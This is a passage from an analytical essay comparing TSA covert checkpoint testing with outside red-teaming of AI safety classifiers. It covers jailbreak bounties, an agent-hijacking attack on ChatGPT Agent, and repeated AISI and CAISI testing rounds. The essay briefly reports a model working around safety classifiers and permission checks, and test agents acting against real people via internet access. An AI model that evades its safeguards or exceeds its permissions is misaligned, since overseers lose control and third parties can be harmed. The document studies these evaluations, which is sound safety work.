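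Contestants in both had no direct programming access, so they couldn't fully automate their attacks, and they couldn't go back a step after being blocked. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back, and it completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Outside testers with more freedom also got further than the contestants. After five days of adapting its strategy to the launch version, Trajectory Labs exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser through a model with Fable's safeguards, and the UK's AISI had partial success within days. Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, a more modest claim than "no universal jailbreak".

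Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic withdrew the models until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. The announcement gave no figure for the increase.

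Fable 5 had already been stricter than its predecessors. Anthropic said its classifiers blocked a much larger "safety margin" of probably harmless requests than at any earlier launch. It believed the Amazon technique had only got requests in this margin past the classifiers, and said every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. That is a good reason to think the leak did little harm, but it doesn't explain why the filter failed to block something it was set to block.

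A wide margin is hardest on people whose honest work resembles an attack. Anthropic has exempted some vetted users from its classifiers, and Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported in October that the company was letting more security professionals use its strongest models with fewer safeguards. This reduces the harm from false alarms without loosening the filter for everyone else, but Anthropic then has to trust its vetting.

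Anthropic's position on the Amazon technique also depended on what counts as a serious jailbreak. When a researcher claimed in June to have broken Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak had to get past the core safeguards, not just the model's own refusals, and give real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

Anthropic later published a draft scale that rates jailbreaks on five levels. A jailbreak gets points for how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others could find it. If it offers nothing beyond existing tools, it gets the lowest level regardless of the other criteria. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious, but one that reveals it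 today scores zero.

The scale is sensible for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it would be a poor measure of whether a filter is improving. The number of serious jailbreaks could fall just because rival models had caught up.

### What hours of attack measure

A bounty measures how long people search before they find a way in, not the system's miss rate. The difference matters because a universal jailbreak, once found, may work nearly every time and for anyone who has a copy. The final system's rate of one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts means that one person found a method after about 30 hours of work, not that a criminal has a 1 in 198,000 chance per request.

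Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in *H* hours is then e^(−*rH*), and a clean record supports the claim that *r* is below about 3/*H*, by the same reasoning as for clean covert tests. For the first bounty's 4,720 hours, the limit is one per 1,570 hours. Attackers in the public challenge found one in 3,700 hours. At that rate, attackers in the first bounty would still have had a 28% chance of finding none, so the two results differ less than they appear to.

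The formula also wrongly treats every hour as equal. A hundred people who each spend ten hours on the same obvious ideas search less deeply than one expert who spends a thousand hours. Participants averaged about 26 hours each in the first bounty and about 11 in the public challenge. In the later tests, the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions from the oldest system took 27 hours each on average, and the one that did so against the exchange classifier took 100. Many participants may therefore have given up before they had a serious chance.

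Pay affects who takes part and for how long. Excluding survey fees, the first bounty paid about $92,000, or roughly $20 an hour on the central estimate. Participants bore most of the risk because unsuccessful searches earned nothing. Some skilled attackers can earn much more elsewhere, and someone who wants a weapon, or has a buyer for a jailbreak, has no reason to report the jailbreak for a prize. Anthropic also chose the first bounty's participants partly for their ethical judgement, which was prudent but excluded the people most like real adversaries.

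FAR.AI's leaderboard measures effort in dollars, so readers can at least compare it with a criminal's budget. The leaderboard can't reveal jailbreaks that someone has found and kept secret, either.

A bounty covers only the system the company gives participants to attack. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months with its bioweapon classifiers off. Attacks on the public product would not have revealed this gap. Participants also can't test what a model does unprompted inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task.

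### Compared with the airport tests

Screening companies knew the FAA's test criteria in advance and could prepare for them. In a bounty, publishing the rules helps the attackers, who are trying to expose weaknesses. The defender still has some of the screening companies' advantage, because it knows the subject of the questions and can train its classifiers on it. Replacing half the questions in the later rounds guarded against training on the exact wording.

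Local TSA officials who tested their own screeners had a reason to want them to pass. Bounties also reverse that incentive, because a bounty hunter gets paid only when the defence fails. But bounty hunters tend to leave when a target looks too hard, as Anthropic found with Fable 5, so the strongest defences may get the least testing. The TSA's testers drew a salary whether or not they got through, and they kept coming back. Paying bounty hunters by the hour solves this problem but gives them less reason to break through.

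The public summaries of the 2015 and 2017 checkpoint tests gave no false-alarm rates. Anthropic published refusal rates for its classifiers through January 2026. Without those rates, the prototype's clean record would have looked far more impressive than it was. For the classifier it retrained after Amazon's report, Anthropic published the share of attacks blocked but no false-alarm rate.

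## What the TSA did with its test findings

The people who found weaknesses in TSA screening usually had no power to fix them. Inspection, the headquarters office that searches for weaknesses, had to report them to the offices that controlled the screeners, procedures and machines. Whether security improved then depended on who had to act, by when, and whether anyone checked the result. Anthropic, by contrast, could retrain its own classifier after a bounty hunter broke it.

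The law requires screeners who fail a covert test to take remedial training, but the TSA supervised this poorly at first. In 2005, GAO found that TSA policy did not say who had to make sure screeners completed the training, and that the agency could not show they had. The TSA has since taken steps to fix both problems. But retraining helps only if the screener was at fault. If the machine can't detect the object, or the written procedure is too vague, someone higher up has to act.

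### Forty-three recommendations

After the FAA neglected its red team's findings, the head of the new TSA promised to track whether his own testers' recommendations led to action. Several years later, the agency still had no system for tracking this. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) covers more than 20,000 covert tests that the TSA's Office of Inspection ran between September 2002 and June 2007. The office briefed the TSA's leaders regularly and sent 43 recommendations to Security Operations, the office in charge of screening. Most concerned training or clearer procedures. Security Operations had acted on 25 of the 43. For the other 18, it had done nothing or had done something with no clear connection to the recommendation.

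Acting on 25 of the 43 recommendations isn't necessarily a bad record. GAO accepted that the TSA had to weigh cost and customer service, and that some recommendations might not be practical. But Security Operations did not systematically record its reasons for not acting on the others, so nobody could tell whether it had rejected a recommendation deliberately or forgotten it. Neither office was tracking the 43 recommendations, and Security Operations worked out what had happened to them because GAO asked.

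For the 25 that did lead to action, neither office sent testers back to check the results, such as whether screeners caught more after getting the training Inspection had recommended. Officials said the TSA had other ways to check whether changes worked, but gave GAO no specifics.

Some weaknesses probably never reached the list. Inspectors did not record equipment failures, reasoning that the dummy bomb might have been too badly made to set off the machine. In tests of checked luggage, they invalidated the result if they decided that faulty equipment had caused the miss. That is fair to the screener, but a real bomb would still have got through. These recording rules may be one reason none of the 43 recommendations concerned equipment.

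GAO recommended that Security Operations consider every recommendation, write down its reasons and check whether its changes worked, for example with follow-up tests. The department agreed.

Eight years later, GAO found a similar gap in the separate programme of tests run by local airport staff. TSA headquarters drew national recommendations from those tests, but it neither required airports to adopt them nor tracked whether they had. The TSA agreed with this criticism too. It introduced improvement plans based on each airport's test results, and in January 2017 it issued guidance on monitoring them.

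### Nine weaknesses and no deadlines

In 2015 the TSA reviewed how it handled known weaknesses and reached much the same conclusion as GAO had in 2008. Inspection's officials said they didn't know all the ways other offices could help fix a weakness, and had no authority to make them help. The TSA therefore created the Security Vulnerability Management Process to track each weakness until someone had dealt with it.

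GAO's 2019 audit describes the process. Inspection submits a weakness to a policy office that reports to the TSA chief of staff. That office passes it to a committee of senior officials or, if the problem is less far-reaching, to a team drawn from across the agency. The committee or team identifies the offices the weakness affects. One office becomes its "owner" and has to analyse it, propose a repair and carry it out. The committee or team can close the case once the TSA is willing to accept the remaining risk.

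By September 2018, Inspection had submitted nine weaknesses, three of which directly concerned checkpoints or checked luggage.

| Weaknesses | Position in September 2018 | Time taken so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed, after the office concerned changed its policy | 2 years |
| 5 | Had an owner; repairs under way for three | 9, 9, 18, 26 and 30 months |
| 3 | Got an owner that month | 4, 5 and 7 months without one |

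GAO did not credit the new process with the one closure, because the office's policy change had already addressed what Inspection had found so far. At a 2019 U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a member summed up the record as "Not one over the past four years." That is a little harsh, since the TSA had closed one weakness and taken interim measures against some of the others. For example, after Inspection found explosives specialists using equipment incorrectly when they cleared passengers, it helped Security Operations send airports guidance while a permanent fix was pending.

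TSA officials said some repairs were delayed because they needed new technology and the agreement of several offices. They also cited a change in the agency's leadership in 2016 and staff changes in one office that held up another repair for more than two years. These reasons explain why a difficult repair might take a long time, but not why the TSA took up to seven months to decide which office was in charge. The policy office was responsible for enforcing deadlines but had not set any. GAO pointed out that the TSA could give a hard problem a long deadline and extend it if necessary. Officials agreed that the process needed deadlines and a way to monitor them.

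The TSA could act faster when a fix mainly required a change of procedure. In early 2016, Security Operations analysed covert tests of carry-on bags by its own testers, by Inspection and by the Inspector General, and found that X-ray operators had trouble judging certain kinds of object in the time they had. The TSA then tried a new procedure at some airports. Passengers had to put electronics larger than a phone in separate bins, screeners advised them to take organic materials out of their bags, and bag searches became more targeted. Detection improved in the trial, and by September 2018 the TSA had trained screeners nationwide in the procedure.

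This is the clearest case in the audit of the TSA fixing a problem found by testing and also testing the fix. The public can't judge how well the fix worked, because the TSA ran the trial itself and has not published the size of the improvement. Security Operations also had no routine for finding such patterns. Its monthly reports to airports listed the steps where screeners failed most often, but not why they failed or whether the problem was worse in certain regions or airport sizes. Officials agreed that a fuller analysis would be useful but said they lacked the resources.

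The TSA made slower progress on checked luggage. The Inspector General's 2014 report found no improvement since 2009 and made five recommendations, and the TSA agreed with all of them. According to DHS Office of Inspector General's *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), the TSA had closed four by June 2019, so one was still open after almost five years. Closing a recommendation means that the TSA took the steps it had agreed to, but only another round of tests could show whether those steps helped.

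### Choosing what to test

The TSA can't fix a weakness that nobody has looked for. Security Operations used a PreCheck lane in only one of its 30 scenarios, although the TSA's risk assessment described 20 attacks through such lanes. All 20 involved explosives, some on the passenger's body and some in a bag. The one PreCheck scenario used a bag, so none covered a device on the tester's body in a PreCheck lane. GAO also found that the test objects did not reflect the threats in the assessment.

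Security Operations said it chose test scenarios mainly by professional judgement. Its managers looked for procedures that screeners often skipped or did badly, such as pat-downs, and also considered past test results, news reports and requests from the TSA's leaders. They did not consult intelligence agencies or classified information. They wanted to find out whether screeners followed the rules, so they looked for scenarios that covered as many rules as possible.

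That aim is legitimate, and GAO's two numbers don't prove that the choice was wrong. The total number of attacks in the risk assessment is secret, and the 20 descriptions of PreCheck attacks may reflect how finely the TSA's analysts divided them up more than how likely they are. But PreCheck screeners follow different procedures from the ordinary ones, so a test programme meant to cover the breadth of the rules should probably have tested PreCheck lanes more than once. Security Operations had no written explanation of its choices, though one might have settled the point.

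Inspection paid much more attention to intelligence and tested only attacks that would kill people if they succeeded. It generally avoided weaknesses that the TSA already understood well, because it could run only a limited number of tests. This makes sense for an office whose job is to find new weaknesses, but somebody also has to retest the known ones after a repair. GAO noted that Inspection might retest in some cases, though the process did not require it.

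Inspection's tests had improved a lot since 2008. It could not estimate a detection rate for the country, or even for a single airport, from its 20,000 early tests because it had not chosen times or checkpoints at random. In 2016 it recruited specialists in statistics and engineering, who calculated how many airports each scenario needed and had those airports chosen at random. The 280 tests of explosive devices in carry-on bags were part of this new programme.

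For a random sample of *n* independent tests with a detection rate *p*, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If screeners detected half the devices, 280 tests would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, or more if results at the same airport tended to be similar. The same formula gives 0.7 points for 20,000 tests, but it only applies to random samples. If Inspection's early testers had mostly arrived at quiet times, and screeners had done ten points better than usual at those times, the measured detection rate would have been about ten points too high no matter how many tests they ran.

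Inspection also began giving a margin of error with every detection rate and deciding before testing which results to exclude, so that staff could not drop awkward ones later. This extra care took time, and although Inspection ran six checkpoint and luggage scenarios in fiscal years 2016 and 2017, it did not finish its first two reports until July 2018, at least nine months after the tests.

GAO's audit ended with nine recommendations, and the TSA agreed with all of them. GAO closed the first as implemented after the TSA supplied documents explaining how it chose scenarios. In April 2019 the TSA also introduced a new way of choosing local scenarios, based on its risk assessments.

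The TSA reviewed its own testing and went further than GAO's criticism, concluding that neither the local results nor those of the travelling headquarters teams were reliable enough for national analysis. It had already stopped using the headquarters tests to check the local ones in December 2018. In March 2020 it began Index Testing, a programme that measures how often screeners at selected airports detect certain objects over time. This design can show whether screening is improving much better than the earlier tests could, provided that the objects stay equally hard to find and screeners don't come to recognise them. However, the department classifies detection rates, so outsiders can't follow the trend.

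### The shoe policy

In August 2006 the TSA began making all passengers take off their shoes at checkpoints, to guard against bombs like the one Richard Reid had tried to set off in his shoes on a flight to Miami in December 2001. On 8 July 2025, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, let passengers keep their shoes on. The Inspector General's testers were examining checkpoints around this time and found a serious problem. The office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that certain body scanners "can't scan shoes" and that the Inspector General thought the policy had inadvertently created a new weakness.

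This finding came with clear duties, unlike the weaknesses in GAO's 2019 audit. The TSA had to respond within 90 days of the final report, and the Inspector General would then judge whether the response was adequate. But Noem controlled who could see the finding.

On 26 August 2025, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent Noem a "seven-day letter", an urgent notice that an agency head must by law pass to Congress within seven days. On 18 September she restricted the finding to 13 people. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* lists them, citing Cuffari's correspondence: three members of Congress, two of the Inspector General's staff, seven employees of the department and one person in the Executive Office of the President. Anyone else needed Noem's written permission. CBS News reported that the TSA's leaders were not among the 13, although their agency would have to make any fixes.

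Cuffari's office issued its final report on 1 November without having received the department's technical comments on the draft. The TSA was required to say within 90 days whether it accepted the findings and what it planned to do, but it had not done so when the deadline passed on 30 January 2026. Cuffari wrote to the department or the TSA in December, February and March. He also asked Noem to lift the restriction, which he said had prevented any substantive discussion with the TSA since September. According to CBS News, no one answered the letters.

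Noem had meanwhile told Congress under oath that "all of the recommendations" were already in place. On 4 March 2026, Cuffari wrote to Ha Nguyen McNeill, the TSA's acting head, that neither the department nor the TSA had given him any written or oral evidence of this. He asked for documents showing what they had done about each recommendation.

Cuffari was right to treat the recommendations as unresolved until somebody produced documents showing that repairs had been made. Noem could have ordered repairs through the seven employees on her list without replying to him. But secrecy can't explain the lack of evidence, because two people in the Inspector General's office were allowed to see the finding and could have received the documents.

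McNeill's testimony complicates the claim that the TSA was not informed. According to a letter to her from Duckworth, a Democrat from Illinois, McNeill told Congress under oath that she read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with its findings and recommendations. This could be consistent with Cuffari's account if McNeill saw a version without the restricted finding, but neither the letter nor the CBS News report confirms that. If she did see the finding, the restriction is a weaker excuse for the TSA's failure to reply, although it still kept the Inspector General's staff from discussing the problem with her staff.

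The 2015 results from Roth's office were also classified, at the lower level of Secret, but Roth testified that both the department and the House committee holding the hearing had received them. The TSA retrained its screeners within months. Cuffari, by contrast, could not discuss the substance of his audit with members of Congress outside the approved group.

Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, took office in late March 2026. Duckworth demanded that the TSA end the shoes-on policy until it had fixed the problems and the Inspector General had tested the fixes. Her letter is a political attack on Noem as well as a safety complaint, and her suggestion that Noem had probably not consulted the TSA properly is a guess. But her request for a new test was good, because the test would have checked the fixes instead of the paperwork.

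The policy was still in place on 18 November 2026, when Mullin defended it before the House Homeland Security Committee. *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’* (Price, 2026) reported that he told Representative Eli Crane, a Republican, that the change had never put anyone at risk. The department might have a reasonable case if other checks make up for what the scanners miss. But Mullin's claim is hard to believe if the Inspector General's testers did find a new way through the checkpoint. The lack of a shoe bombing since July 2025 is weak evidence for his claim, because such attacks were very rare under the old policy too.

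### Who needs to know

The TSA has a good reason to limit who knows about a weakness. A terrorist who learned which scanners miss which objects could plan around them, and the TSA can't replace its machines quickly. Each person who knows also adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1.3% for 13 people and 5% for 50. For 388 people, roughly the number of TSA employees who received the 2006 e-mail about covert testers, it is 32%.

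On those numbers, telling a few dozen TSA managers and engineers about a weakness would have added less than four percentage points to the risk of a leak, and would have let them start on a repair. Secrecy is most useful when it gives people time to fix the weakness. The longer it stays open, the more chances an attacker has to discover it without a leak.

According to GAO, the TSA's Security Operations already sent airport directors a classified spreadsheet of test results every month and discussed the results in classified conference calls. All ten directors GAO interviewed found the data useful. Screeners often need even less detail than directors. A director can tell them to check shoes more often without saying which scanner has a problem, though some screeners might guess.

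Keeping the finding secret also helped less than it would have for an obscure hiding place, because anyone at an airport could see that passengers were keeping their shoes on, and Reid had made shoes an obvious place to try. Details such as which scanners had the problem and how often objects got through were still worth hiding. But once newspapers had reported the general finding, restricting it had much less benefit.

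The quickest fix would have been to make passengers take off their shoes again, which Noem could have ordered without publishing the reason. The order would have hinted at a weakness, but only as the TSA was fixing it. A fix that relied on new scanners would take much longer and give the department a stronger reason to keep the details within a small group. That group would still have to include the people at the TSA who buy, test and run the scanners.

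## What AI companies did with outside testers' findings

Like the TSA's covert testers, outside testers of AI filters can report a weakness but depend on others to fix it. AI companies usually fix weaknesses faster than the TSA did, but it is often harder to learn whether anyone retested the repaired filter or the company released the model with weaknesses it knew about. Most of the public evidence comes from AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, and from companies' accounts of working with them.

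### Jailbreaks in every system tested

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summed up two years of testing. AISI's red team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had attacked. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Some filters had still become much harder to break. AISI compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's protection against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break the second's. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

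Closing one well-known hole could account for much of the gain, because the tester broke the first system with a weakness that was already public but had to invent a new jailbreak for the second. Luck could also have contributed. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, and two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least *r* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *r*). For the ratio here, *r* = 42, that is about 2%, so luck would be an unlikely explanation if the pair had been chosen in advance. But AISI presented the pair as an example, and it has studied more than 30 systems. If it picked these two because the change was large, they are much weaker evidence that the second system was harder to break.

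AISI's other results suggest that the improvement was real but narrow. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and some systems answered certain harmful requests with no jailbreak at all. Models published for download were especially weak, and the talk *State of Jailbreaks* reported that they were 15 times easier to break than closed systems.

More capable models were not reliably safer either. In a public attack contest, models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. AISI concluded that resistance depended mostly on how much effort a company put into its defences. If so, a company should be able to improve its filter by acting on test findings.

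### From report to repair in 2025

In July 2025, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and uses other software on a user's behalf. Early access had helped the testers learn how the system worked before they attacked the released version. They found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. Then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent itself. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

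OpenAI's account doesn't mention a retest by CAISI. A retest may have mattered less here than for a jailbreak, because part of the problem was ordinary faulty software, which programmers can often fix permanently. Anthropic has also said that software flaws are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes, model versions with some safeguards removed, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. It also stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts. AISI attacked the filter, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two organizations met about once a week.

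AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led the company to retrain its classifiers. Others exposed mistakes in how the product was set up, which let harmful text in or out unchecked. Testing the classifiers alone would have missed those mistakes, just as testing a body scanner alone would miss a careless pat-down.

These repeated rounds let OpenAI check whether its changes had worked, which the TSA's Inspection office did not do for its own recommendations in 2008. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Experts could apparently still get past them, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings while the experts were developing them. OpenAI argued that a real attacker would probably be banned before succeeding. That is plausible but untested, because the bans were off during the tests. A patient attacker might also spread the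 work over several accounts.

Anthropic described similar work with both agencies on the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave testers versions of the model that ranged from unprotected to fully guarded, along with design documents and a list of known weaknesses, so they could target their search. Anthropic patched some of the flaws they found. It redesigned the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because blocking only that attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. The exchange classifier that Anthropic announced four months later may have been part of this redesign, though the company has not linked the two.

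Anthropic's account gives no dates for reports or repairs, so readers can't tell how fast the company acted. The account also mentions a recent universal jailbreak that Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards, so at least one known weakness may have remained unfixed in a model that people were using.

### Three OpenAI releases in 2026

OpenAI's system cards report AISI's findings on cyberattacks for successive models. The middle column covers universal jailbreaks that made the model help with forbidden cyber tasks.

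| Model | What AISI found | Position at release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One jailbreak, after six hours of expert work | OpenAI had updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6 | Jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | OpenAI had worked to fix those reported, and AISI expected to find similar ones |
| GPT-6 Astra | No AISI round in the card's section on jailbreak testing | Four private testing organisations had found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

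AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. AISI could not check OpenAI's fix because the version OpenAI provided had what the company called a configuration issue. The issue was probably an accident, but a short delay would have allowed a proper retest. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from its other outside cyber tests, which is useful evidence about those attacks but doesn't show whether that version blocks AISI's jailbreak.

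For GPT-5.6, released in July, AISI could see the monitoring model's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and each classifier's verdict as it was issued. AISI's jailbreaks allowed long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI had meanwhile spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one processor running for 80 years, on its own automated search for jailbreaks. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of tasks before repairs and on none afterwards. That result covers only one jailbreak, however, and AISI's warning was about others that nobody had found yet.

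OpenAI therefore released GPT-5.6 knowing that expert testers expected to break it again. A rule against releasing any model that experts can jailbreak would probably have stopped every release so far. OpenAI says it aims only to make attackers need considerable time and effort. It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 met that aim. AISI often needed only hours, but it had inside information that a criminal wouldn't. FAR.AI tested the version called GPT-5.6 Sol after the repairs and found no low-effort universal jailbreak, but it may have known less about how the filter worked.

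OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company replayed jailbreaks from earlier tests, and that the ones reported for cyberattacks no longer produced a working exploit that counted as a success on its benchmark. Replaying old findings is a good way to catch fixes that have stopped working. OpenAI also found new jailbreaks in its own searches and added protections against them before it continued testing.

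But OpenAI's card does not mention the testers who had beaten the cyber safeguards of the two earlier models in its account of jailbreak testing. The card does not explain why, but one possible reason is that AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests. In August, AISI had reported that AI agents in one of its tests had used their internet access to act against real people. On 1 October, four weeks after Astra's release, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. When one government team does much of the most thorough testing, a pause in its work can leave a gap that private testers may not fill.

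### A stronger filter or a stricter one

The Astra card also reports both kinds of error from an outside test of biological safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent harmful and harmless requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and later to Astra, both with safeguards on. OpenAI ran its own biology test on the models without the classifiers around them. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for GPT-5.6 Sol and the second is for Astra.

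| Test | Harmful requests missed | False alarms | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's | 33.8%, then 17.1% | 1.0%, then 4.7% | 2.7, then 2.6 |
| OpenAI's own, most severe requests | 5.7%, then 0.2% | 1.1%, then 2.2% | 3.9, then 4.9 |

The last column is a calculation from the published rates. It uses the same simple model as the earlier example of a screener with a threshold of suspicion. If a filter stops a share *H* of harmful requests and a share *F* of harmless ones, the distance between the two groups, in standard deviations, is

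*z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Moving the threshold changes both shares but leaves the distance the same.

In SecureBio's test, the filter missed half as many harmful requests as before but was hardly better at telling them from harmless ones. The whole improvement could have come from making the filter stricter. In OpenAI's own test, the filter became clearly better at telling the two apart.

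The two tests covered different layers of the defence, and SecureBio may think the filter should refuse some requests that OpenAI's policy allows. Some of OpenAI's test requests also came from the same kinds of sources as its training data, which could have made them easier for the new model. Neither result is conclusive, but OpenAI's figures alone would have made the defence look stronger.

### A retest for Fable 5

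After the Amazon researchers' bypass of Claude Fable 5, export controls barred only foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone while it retrained a classifier.

This time a government body tested the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI tried the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic's announcement includes no figures from CAISI, and because the praise covers both versions, it doesn't show how much the repair helped.

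The case also shows a drawback of fixing software everywhere at once, because the retrained classifier's extra false alarms reached every user. The TSA could first try a new procedure at a few airports to see whether it caused long queues. AI companies can also start with a small share of users, but an urgent repair leaves less time for that.

### Who controls access and publication

Government testing of AI filters has mostly depended on voluntary agreements. CAISI's predecessor, part of the US standards agency NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said the plan was to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. In May 2026, the UK's AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. Anthropic lists its work with both governments among its voluntary commitments.

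A company can therefore withhold a model from a tester before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had done this to AISI with Claude Mythos 5.1, which was then available only to selected US organisations. AISI was to receive the model later. Testing after release can still find weaknesses, but by then people are using the model, and changing its safeguards may disrupt their work.

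Companies also control much of what the public learns. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with the two agencies, while AISI and NIST (2025) announced the collaboration and referred readers to the companies' websites for details. AISI's trends report used the agency's own results but did not name the models it compared, because AISI wanted to show trends without ranking developers. The public could learn that a leading system had failed in 10 minutes, but not which company had made it.

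OpenAI published AISI's unfavourable results on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also disclosed that GPT-5.6's monitoring system missed 19.4% of a deliberately difficult set of cyber cases. It deserves some credit for this, because a company interested only in its reputation would have left these results out.

There are good reasons to withhold some details. Anyone can copy a working jailbreak, and AISI keeps its most dangerous test tasks secret to prevent misuse. OpenAI wrote that seeing the model's reasoning and internal safeguard policies gave its own red team a significant advantage, and publishing that information would presumably help criminals too.

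These reasons don't apply to the date of a report, the number of test rounds or whether an outsider checked the final version. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that outside assessments disclose the system tested, the methods and resources used, and the checks on the results. Its account of AISI's work on GPT-5.6 only partly meets that standard, because it describes the testers' access well but omits the number of rounds and the time each jailbreak took.

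### Testers without an invitation

Terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so researchers who have no agreement with a company may lose their accounts or fear a lawsuit if they report a jailbreak. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI was far behind software security in handling such reports.

They proposed a standard report form and an agreed code of conduct for researchers. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and promise legal protection, known as a safe harbour, to people who test in good faith. A shared system would pass reports to every organisation that might be affected. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak for one company's model may work on another's, whereas a bug in one company's website usually affects only that company.

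A safe harbour can stop the company from suing, but it can't bind a public prosecutor. It also needs a workable definition of good faith, or a criminal caught attacking a model could claim to be a researcher. Broad programmes could attract many worthless reports, though a standard form should make these quicker to reject.

Anthropic has adopted parts of this approach. After Fable 5's suspension, it opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks on that model and began drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. The reporting programme covers only one model and one kind of misuse, so it is much narrower than the one Longpre and colleagues wanted.

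### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements.

Companies that accept the code's safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also agree not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A company can ask these evaluators to delay publication, but generally for no more than 30 business days. These commitments cover some of what Longpre and colleagues asked for. Under the Act, the European Commission can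 also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

The United States has no federal equivalent. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model's risks, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* called for the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI.

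Several proposals in Congress would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Neither had become law by early December.

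The Fable 5 case shows that the US government has strong but blunt powers over AI companies. It could use export controls to force a model off the market within days, but it had no general right to inspect the model's safeguards beforehand. Such a right would let officials find a weakness earlier and ask for a repair before anyone had to lose access.

### Fast repairs without a right of entry

OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent's flaws in a day, while the TSA took up to seven months just to decide which office should deal with a weakness. Part of this gap exists because software can be updated faster than body scanners can be replaced. But deciding who is responsible requires no new equipment, and an AI company whose own engineers run the filter can do that quickly.

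The TSA is much easier for outsiders to hold to account than AI companies are. The Inspector General can test a checkpoint without the agency's permission, and GAO can ask for the records and count how many recommendations led to action. Nobody has published a similar count for the reports that AISI and CAISI sent to AI companies. AISI can buy access to a public chatbot like any other customer, but it needs the company's help to see prototypes, classifier scores or an unreleased model. Relying on that help could make a tester reluctant to publish criticism, although there is no direct evidence that this has happened.

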